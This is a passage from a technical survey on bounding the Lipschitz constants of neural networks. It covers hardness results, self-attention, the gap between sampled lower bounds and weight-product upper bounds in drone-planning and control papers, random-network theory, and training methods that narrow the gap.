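A network's size doesn't reliably predict how long an exact method will take. In Nazarov and colleagues' experiments, LipMIP quickly solved a network with 40 hidden units in two layers but timed out on one with 40 hidden units in five layers.

### What the hardness results mean

The exact methods can take exponential time, and there is strong reason to think that no exact method can always avoid this. Scaman and Virmaux prove that it is NP-hard to decide, given the weights of a two-layer ReLU network and a number ℓ, whether the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant over all inputs is at most ℓ.

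The proof needs only a network with one output and no biases. Let f(x) be the sum of relu(mᵢ · x) over l units, where the vectors mᵢ are linearly independent. The gradient at x is the sum of the mᵢ whose units are on. Because the mᵢ are independent, every on/off combination occurs at some input, so computing L means finding the subset with the longest sum. This is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, a standard NP-hard problem.

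The theorem does not rule out efficiently computing a good approximation. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out for the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Let d be the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to its numbers of inputs and units. For any constant c > 0, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order d^(1−c) of the true Lipschitz constant for every ReLU network with one output. The proof relates the Lipschitz constant to the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two connected, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

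Their theorem does not cover the Euclidean norm directly, but it implies a limit on approximating the Euclidean constant. For a network with n inputs, the Euclidean and infinity-norm constants differ by a factor of at most √n, and n is at most of order d. An algorithm that approximated the Euclidean constant within a factor r would therefore approximate the infinity-norm constant within a factor r√n. The theorem thus rules out an r smaller than about d^(1/2−c) that holds for every network.

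Both theorems are about what an algorithm can guarantee for all networks. Neither shows that a particular trained network is hard, and the exact methods solve many small ones in seconds. LipBaB creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems for a network with p linear regions in the domain, and usually far fewer. A trained network might have few relevant regions, or a single region that is clearly the steepest. The theorems also don't imply that a given upper bound is loose. Even the weight product is exact for the networks that Piat and colleagues built with aligned layers, and training can bring the bound and the constant closer together.

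Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out a general method that is both fast and reliably tight. When a network is too large for L to be computed exactly, a weight-based bound of 10⁶ is consistent with an L of 10 or of 10⁶. A large gap between the bounds, like the 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, does not show which one is closer to L.

### Self-attention

For transformers, the network's structure can rule out any finite global bound. A self-attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from applying softmax to dot products between tokens. In the simplest case, each token is a single number and all the weight matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is then

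y₁ = Σ e^(x₁xⱼ) xⱼ / Σ e^(x₁xⱼ),

where both sums run over all the tokens. Suppose the three tokens are 0, R and −R. Differentiating gives

∂y₁/∂x₁ = (2R² + 1)/3.

A small increase in x₁ moves some of the weight from −R to R. Both the amount of weight that moves and the difference between the two values are proportional to R, so the slope grows with R². It is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no finite L holds for all inputs. Luo and colleagues credit the general result to Kim and colleagues, who proved it in 2021.

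A sampled maximum for such a layer is always finite, even though the layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Sampling tokens between −10 and 10 estimates a different local constant from sampling them between −100 and 100, so any Lipschitz estimate for a transformer needs to specify the domain. A bounded domain is often natural, because pixel values have a fixed range and a language model's vocabulary has finitely many embeddings.

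On a bounded domain, upper bounds exist. Luo and colleagues quote one from Castin and colleagues (2024) for a layer with n tokens whose combined vector has length at most δ:

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² δ⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

W_V is the matrix that produces the vectors to average, and A combines the two matrices used to compute the dot products. For large δ, the bound grows with the square of δ, as the slope in the example does, and with the square root of n. The smallest ball around zero that contains the input with tokens 0, 10 and −10 has δ² = 200. Castin and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 1,249 for L on this ball, where L is at least 67.

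An earlier formula in the survey, from Hu and colleagues, gives 4,800 for the same ball and grows with the square of n. As the survey states it, the formula is also not a valid upper bound for small inputs. It tends to zero as the ball around zero shrinks, but near zero the layer averages its tokens and has Lipschitz constant ‖W_V‖.

Yudin and colleagues (2025) get a tighter bound by using the actual attention weights. At the tokens 0, 10 and −10, their formula gives about 134, twice the true Jacobian norm of 67. But the formula depends on the input, so evaluating it at one point bounds the Jacobian norm only at that point. To certify a region, one would need an upper bound on the formula over that region.

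Combining layers makes the bounds much worse, because the per-layer bounds multiply, as in the weight product. If the tokens stayed within the same ball through twelve such layers, Castin and colleagues' bound for the whole stack would be about 10³⁷.

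## Lower and upper bounds on the same network

L lies between the sampled maximum and a certified upper bound. The effect of the gap between them depends on the formula in which L is used. In a robustness radius, using an upper bound of twice L halves the radius. If L is in an exponent, the same overestimate can make the guarantee worthless.

### One margin, three radii

Suppose a two-class classifier uses the score difference f(x) − (a + 0.05), where f is the three-unit network with a = 0.4. At x = a the network outputs a, so the margin is 0.05. Raising x by 0.001 covers the whole steep stretch, which raises the output by 0.05 and brings the score difference exactly to the decision boundary.

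| Value used for L | Where it comes from | Radius (margin divided by L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Samples that all missed the steep stretch | 0.05 |
| 50 | The true constant | 0.001 |
| 120 | Weight-product bound | 0.0004 |

The first radius is 50 times too large. The third is safe but less than half the largest safe radius. A user who knew only that L lies between 1 and 120 could guarantee a radius of 0.0004. Because L is at least 1, no better estimate of L could raise this guarantee above 0.05.

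### An error bound with L in the exponent

*Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps*, a May 2026 paper on planning drone flights, reports lower and upper Lipschitz bounds for five trained networks. The drone should spend time over each part of an area in proportion to a target density, such as demand for phone coverage. The method starts with a simple path that covers a ring evenly. A neural network gives a velocity for every position and every time s from 0 to 1, and moving each point of the path along these velocities produces the final path. The flow map is the function that takes each starting point to its end point.

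Let L_v be the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to position. To see how it affects the drone's accuracy, suppose two points start together, one following the learned velocity and the other the ideal velocity, and let r(s) be the distance between them. The learned velocity differs between their two positions by at most L_v × r(s). At the second point's position, it also differs from the ideal velocity by some error b(s). Hence

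r′(s) ≤ L_v r(s) + b(s).

An error at time s can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(L_v(1 − s)) before the end, and this factor never exceeds e^(L_v). Averaging over starting points gives

W₂ ≤ e^(L_v) × ε_v.

Here ε_v is the root-mean-square velocity error, which the paper estimates from the training loss as 0.04 to 0.05. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the achieved density and the target, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that mass must move to turn one density into the other.

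To estimate the lower bound, the paper draws 1,024 random times and positions, runs ten power iterations at each, and takes the largest result. The Jacobian with respect to position is a 2 × 2 matrix, so two reverse passes would have given it exactly. The paper reports only a single range, from 2 to 4, for all five networks. The upper bound is the weight-product bound. The network has five weight matrices and four layers of SiLU, a smooth activation whose slope reaches 1.0998, so this bound is the product of the five spectral norms times 1.0998⁴.

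| Target | Weight-product bound on L_v | Error bound with L_v = 3 | Error bound with the weight product | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian peaks | 116.3 | 0.78 | 10⁴⁹ | 0.095 |
| Two-level density on a disc | 40.2 | 0.80 | 10¹⁶ | 0.067 |
| Two peaks, shorter training | 105.4 | 0.80 | 10⁴⁴ | 0.118 |
| Two peaks, no-fly zone | 75.3 | 1.00 | 10³¹ | 0.132 |
| Two peaks, no-fly zone and acceleration penalty | 33.1 | 1.00 | 10¹³ | 0.173 |

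The paper gives a certified error bound of about 10⁴⁴, which is consistent with the third network. All five values are useless as error bounds, because the area has radius 1 and two densities inside it can never be more than 2 apart. The bound also affects how long the drone has to fly. Longer flights reduce the random part of the coverage error but not the part from e^(L_v) × ε_v, so with the certified value no flight is long enough to guarantee anything.

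The paper calls the figures of 0.8 to 1.0 a diagnostic, not a certificate. The theorem needs an upper bound on L_v, and a sampled maximum is a lower bound. The figures are about six to twelve times the measured errors, but this is weak support for the value 3, because any value above 1.25 would also have given figures above the measured errors for all five networks.

The value 3 is also only the middle of the sampled range. With L_v = 4, the error bound is between 2.1 and 2.7, which is too large to be informative. No valid upper bound on L_v can be below the sampled maximum, so for a network with a sampled maximum of 4, even the tightest possible certificate would leave the error bound too large to be informative. A different formula would then be needed. The paper suggests using a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which measures only how fast nearby points move apart, not how fast they approach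 or circle each other.

For networks with a lower sampled maximum, a tighter upper bound could help, but the weight-product bound would have to fall below about 3.8. Dropping the time column from the first weight matrix is an easy way to lower the bound slightly, because that column has no effect on L_v and can only raise the matrix's norm. LipSDP could probably lower the bound much more. Its matrix for this network would have just over 1,000 rows, similar to the matrix for the network that the standard solver handled in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

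The velocity network's sampled maximum varied by at most 7% across ten random seeds, but all of them could have missed the same narrow region. If each seed drew new points, the 10,240 points give 95% confidence that the Jacobian norm exceeds the largest value found on at most 0.03% of the sampling distribution, though it could be much larger there. The points also come from the straight paths used in training, whereas the proof compares velocities at positions on the learned and ideal paths, which may lie elsewhere.

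### A domain with a hole

For the flow map, the paper uses central differences with h = 0.001 at 2,048 points. The sampled maxima for the five networks, in the order of the table, are 2.7, 2.0, 3.8, 2.4 and 1.6, and results from three seeds agree to within 2%. The certified upper bound, e raised to the weight-product bound, is between about 10¹⁴ and 10⁵⁰.

The flow map's domain is a disc of radius 1 with a small disc of radius δ removed from its centre. Because this domain is not convex, L can exceed the supremum of the Jacobian norm by a factor of up to π/2. This does not affect the paper's theorems about the flow map, because their proofs use only the Jacobian norm.

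The edge of the hole is a bigger worry, because the map may be steepest there. Suppose the target is uniform over the full disc, so that the ideal map has to close the hole. It then moves a point at distance r from the centre to distance

√((r² − δ²)/(1 − δ²)).

The slope of this expression is infinite at r = δ, but with δ = 0.01 it exceeds 2 on only 0.003% of the ring, and 2,048 uniform samples all miss that part with probability 93%. One of the five targets, the two-level density, covers the full disc. Its trained network is smooth and probably does not reproduce the infinite slope, but even if the network were much steeper at the edge, the sampled maximum would likely still be 2.0, with close agreement between seeds.

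### A guarantee that holds empirically

Control engineers face the same choice between a sampled constant and a proved one. *Joint Observer-Based Output-Feedback Robust Guidance and Control Funnel Synthesis* (Chang, Shakeri and Mesbahi, 2026) plans a vehicle's path together with a funnel, a series of ellipsoids around the path that should contain the vehicle despite disturbances and noisy sensors. At each time step, the method needs a local Lipschitz constant for the nonlinear part of the vehicle's dynamics. Under the paper's assumptions about the size of the disturbances, a vehicle inside the funnel stays inside if that constant is large enough and certain matrix inequalities hold.

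Chang and colleagues estimate the constant by sampling and therefore state that the result "holds empirically". They mention a global Lipschitz constant as an alternative but describe it as generally too conservative. As in the drone paper, they don't treat the sampled estimate as proof, but here they use it directly to design the controller. If the estimate is too low, the funnel may be too narrow.

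Their samples all lie on the boundary of a ball around each planned position, so they can miss a steep region inside the ball. For example, the three-unit network has slope 1 at both ends of an interval that extends 0.01 either side of the middle of its steep stretch.

A local Lipschitz constant could have been proved for the vehicle in the simulations, which is a unicycle model. Its nonlinear terms are the speed times the cosine of the heading and the speed times the sine of the heading. Changing the speed moves this pair of numbers at rate 1. Changing the heading moves it at right angles to that, at a rate equal to the speed. The Jacobian norm is therefore the larger of 1 and the speed, so a speed limit inside the funnel would give a proved local constant without the conservatism of a global one. The reported solution also violates the matrix inequalities by up to 0.00135, so a strict guarantee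 would need a correction for that.

### Where L lies for random networks

When the lower and upper bounds are far apart, they don't show which is closer to L. Mathematicians have largely answered this question for ReLU networks with random weights. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) covers networks with d inputs, one output and k hidden layers of N units. The weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/N, except in the output layer, where the variance is 1. Networks are usually initialized in a similar way before training.

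The typical gradient length can be estimated by working backwards from the output. The vector of N output weights has squared length about N. At each hidden layer, about half the units are off, which halves the squared length, and multiplying by the next random matrix doubles it back. Multiplying by the first weight matrix, which has d columns, leaves d partial derivatives, each with variance about 1. The gradient at a fixed input therefore has length about √d, or 28 for 784 pixels, whatever the depth.

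For one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, L is between 0.18√d and a fixed multiple of √d, for almost any width and any biases. The upper bound holds even though L is a supremum over all inputs and the network may have an enormous number of linear regions. For deeper networks that are wide enough, L is at least √d/4, but Geuchen and colleagues' upper bound includes the factor (3√2)^k, which is about 1,400 for five hidden layers.

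A rough calculation shows why so many regions raise the maximum so little. Suppose the gradient's length in any one region exceeds its typical value by t with probability about e^(−t²/2). The largest excess among M regions is then about √(2 ln M), which grows very slowly with M. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper bound of (eN/(d + 1))^(k(d + 1)) on the number of combinations of active units. Using this bound for M gives an excess of order √(kd ln(N/d)), which for a shallow network is not much more than √d.

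Dirksen and colleagues improve on this by taking into account that nearby inputs tend to have similar gradients. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, they prove that L is of order

√(d ln(ek)).

Even with 100 hidden layers, the factor √(ln(ek)) is only about 2.4, so a single sampled gradient is within that factor of L, up to the theorem's unspecified constants.

Nearly all of the gap between the lower and upper bounds comes from the upper bound, the weight product. The theorem requires a width of order dk⁶ ln(ek), or about 150,000 units for d = 100 inputs and k = 3 hidden layers if the unspecified constant is 1. At that width, the usual estimates for the norms of random matrices give a weight product of about 4,500, while √(d ln(ek)) is about 14.

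Adding biases to a network cannot lower L, because the function f(tx)/t has the same Lipschitz constant as f and approaches the network without biases as t grows. The biases become negligible in that limit. Dirksen and colleagues also give an upper bound of order √d × (√k + √(ln N)) for common bias distributions, such as the normal distribution. The proved range for L is therefore wider with biases, but it no longer grows exponentially with depth.

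Sampling does much worse when the distance between inputs is the sum of the absolute changes. The Jacobian norm is then the largest absolute partial derivative. At a typical input with 784 pixels, this is a little over 3, because the partial derivatives are roughly normal variables. But the supremum over inputs is again of order √(d ln(ek)), because at some inputs the gradient is unusually large along a single coordinate. An estimate from a single gradient is therefore too low by a factor that grows almost as fast as √d.

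None of this covers trained networks, and training can make a network steeper in ways that random weights do not. In one of Khromov and Singh's small networks, the sampled maximum more than tripled late in training.

### Training that narrows the gap

One can also train a network to have a low upper bound. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm whenever that norm exceeds a chosen limit. The drone paper recommends this method but did not try it. With a limit of 1 for each layer, the bound on L_v would be 1.0998⁴, or 1.46, and e^(L_v) would be at most 4.3. The present networks have sampled maxima of 2 to 4, which are above this bound, so networks trained under the limit would have to be different functions, perhaps with a larger velocity error ε_v.

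The acceleration penalty in the last row of the table shows a similar trade-off, with a flatter network that matches the target less well. The weight-product bound is 33.1, down from 75.3 for the network that has only the no-fly zone. The flow map's sampled maximum fell from 2.4 to 1.6, while the measured error rose from 0.132 to 0.173.

Other methods build the limit into the layers. An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) rescales the columns of its weight matrix so that it cannot increase distances. A convex potential layer (CPL) computes

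h − (2/‖W‖²) W relu(Wᵀh + b),

which also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With a single number as input, its slope is 1 where the unit is off and −1 where it is on. The Sandwich layer generates only weights that satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition. MaxMin and FullSort replace ReLU with sorting, which rearranges the values of the units without shrinking any change in them.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, argue for the simpler approach of penalising the weight-product bound during training. They reason that many different weights can produce nearly the same function, some with a much lower product. For instance, in a network without activation functions, two layers can stretch one direction by 10 and then shrink it by 10. The function is the identity, with L = 1, but the weight product is 10. They prove that for a chain of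 square matrices whose product is the identity, minimising the weight product reduces it to exactly 1.

Similarly, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In the three-unit network, using the factors 1, 7 and 7 turns the two weight matrices into (1, 7, 7) and (1, 7, −7). Each has norm √99, so the bound falls from 120 to 99. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best factors in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, and lowered its bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, which splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into one condition per layer, gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes.

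Rescaling cannot remove every kind of looseness. The function relu(−1000 relu(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its weight product is a million. Biases can also hide cancellation: sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, while its weight product is 2. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace each unit with a pair, cos(z) and sin(z). The slopes of the pair are −sin(z) and cos(z), whose squares add up to 1, so no input can switch the pair off. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

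w sin(z + b) = (w sin b) cos(z) + (w cos b) sin(z).

In this form, the two sine terms in the example have weights that add up to zero, and the weight product is zero too.

During training, the penalty is a multiplier times the weight-product bound. Every 200 steps, the method scales the multiplier by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks once it is below. On MNIST, with ten target bounds from 10 to 100, the cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at the seven largest bounds, and CPL had the lowest at the other three (10, 12.9 and 16.7). At a bound of 100, the cosine–sine network's loss was 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Sandwich.

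An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also beat Sandwich at the three largest bounds. The ReLU network's training loss was six times that of the cosine–sine network at a bound of 10, twelve times at 27.8 and less than twice at 100, so the new activation helped most at intermediate bounds. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound, so the differences in training loss had little effect on classification.

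The second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the cosine–sine network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The other constrained networks did about as well as PCA or worse. However, the limit of 1 applies to a norm that each network learns during training, not to Euclidean distance. The corresponding Euclidean bound is the condition number of the learned norm's matrix, which the method does not limit.

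For each autoencoder, Kuang and colleagues also searched for a pair of inputs with a large ratio of output distance to input distance. This ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant in the network's own norm, to set beside the upper bound. The table shows the ranges over five sizes of autoencoder.

| Network | Largest ratio found | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine–sine | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
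| ReLU with the same penalty | 0.25 to 0.51 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| FullSort | 0.65 to 0.99 | 1 |
| Sandwich | 0.11 to 0.39 | 1 |
| CPL | 0.09 to 0.46 | 1 |

For the cosine–sine network, the upper bound on L is 1.3 to 1.9 times the lower bound. It is at least eight times the lower bound for the drone's velocity network, and about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound for ResNet50.

CPL's bracket is much wider probably because the search was poor, not because the certificate is loose. Its reconstruction errors are almost identical to PCA's, which suggests it has learned nearly the same function. PCA projects images onto a few directions and leaves any step along those directions unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1 in every norm. If CPL approximates PCA, its constant is close to 1, and the smallest ratio in the table, 0.09, is more than ten times too low.

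These networks are all small, and MNIST is the only dataset. Whether the lower and upper bounds can be this close for large models is an open question. The language model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* matched an ordinary model's accuracy only with an extremely large upper bound.
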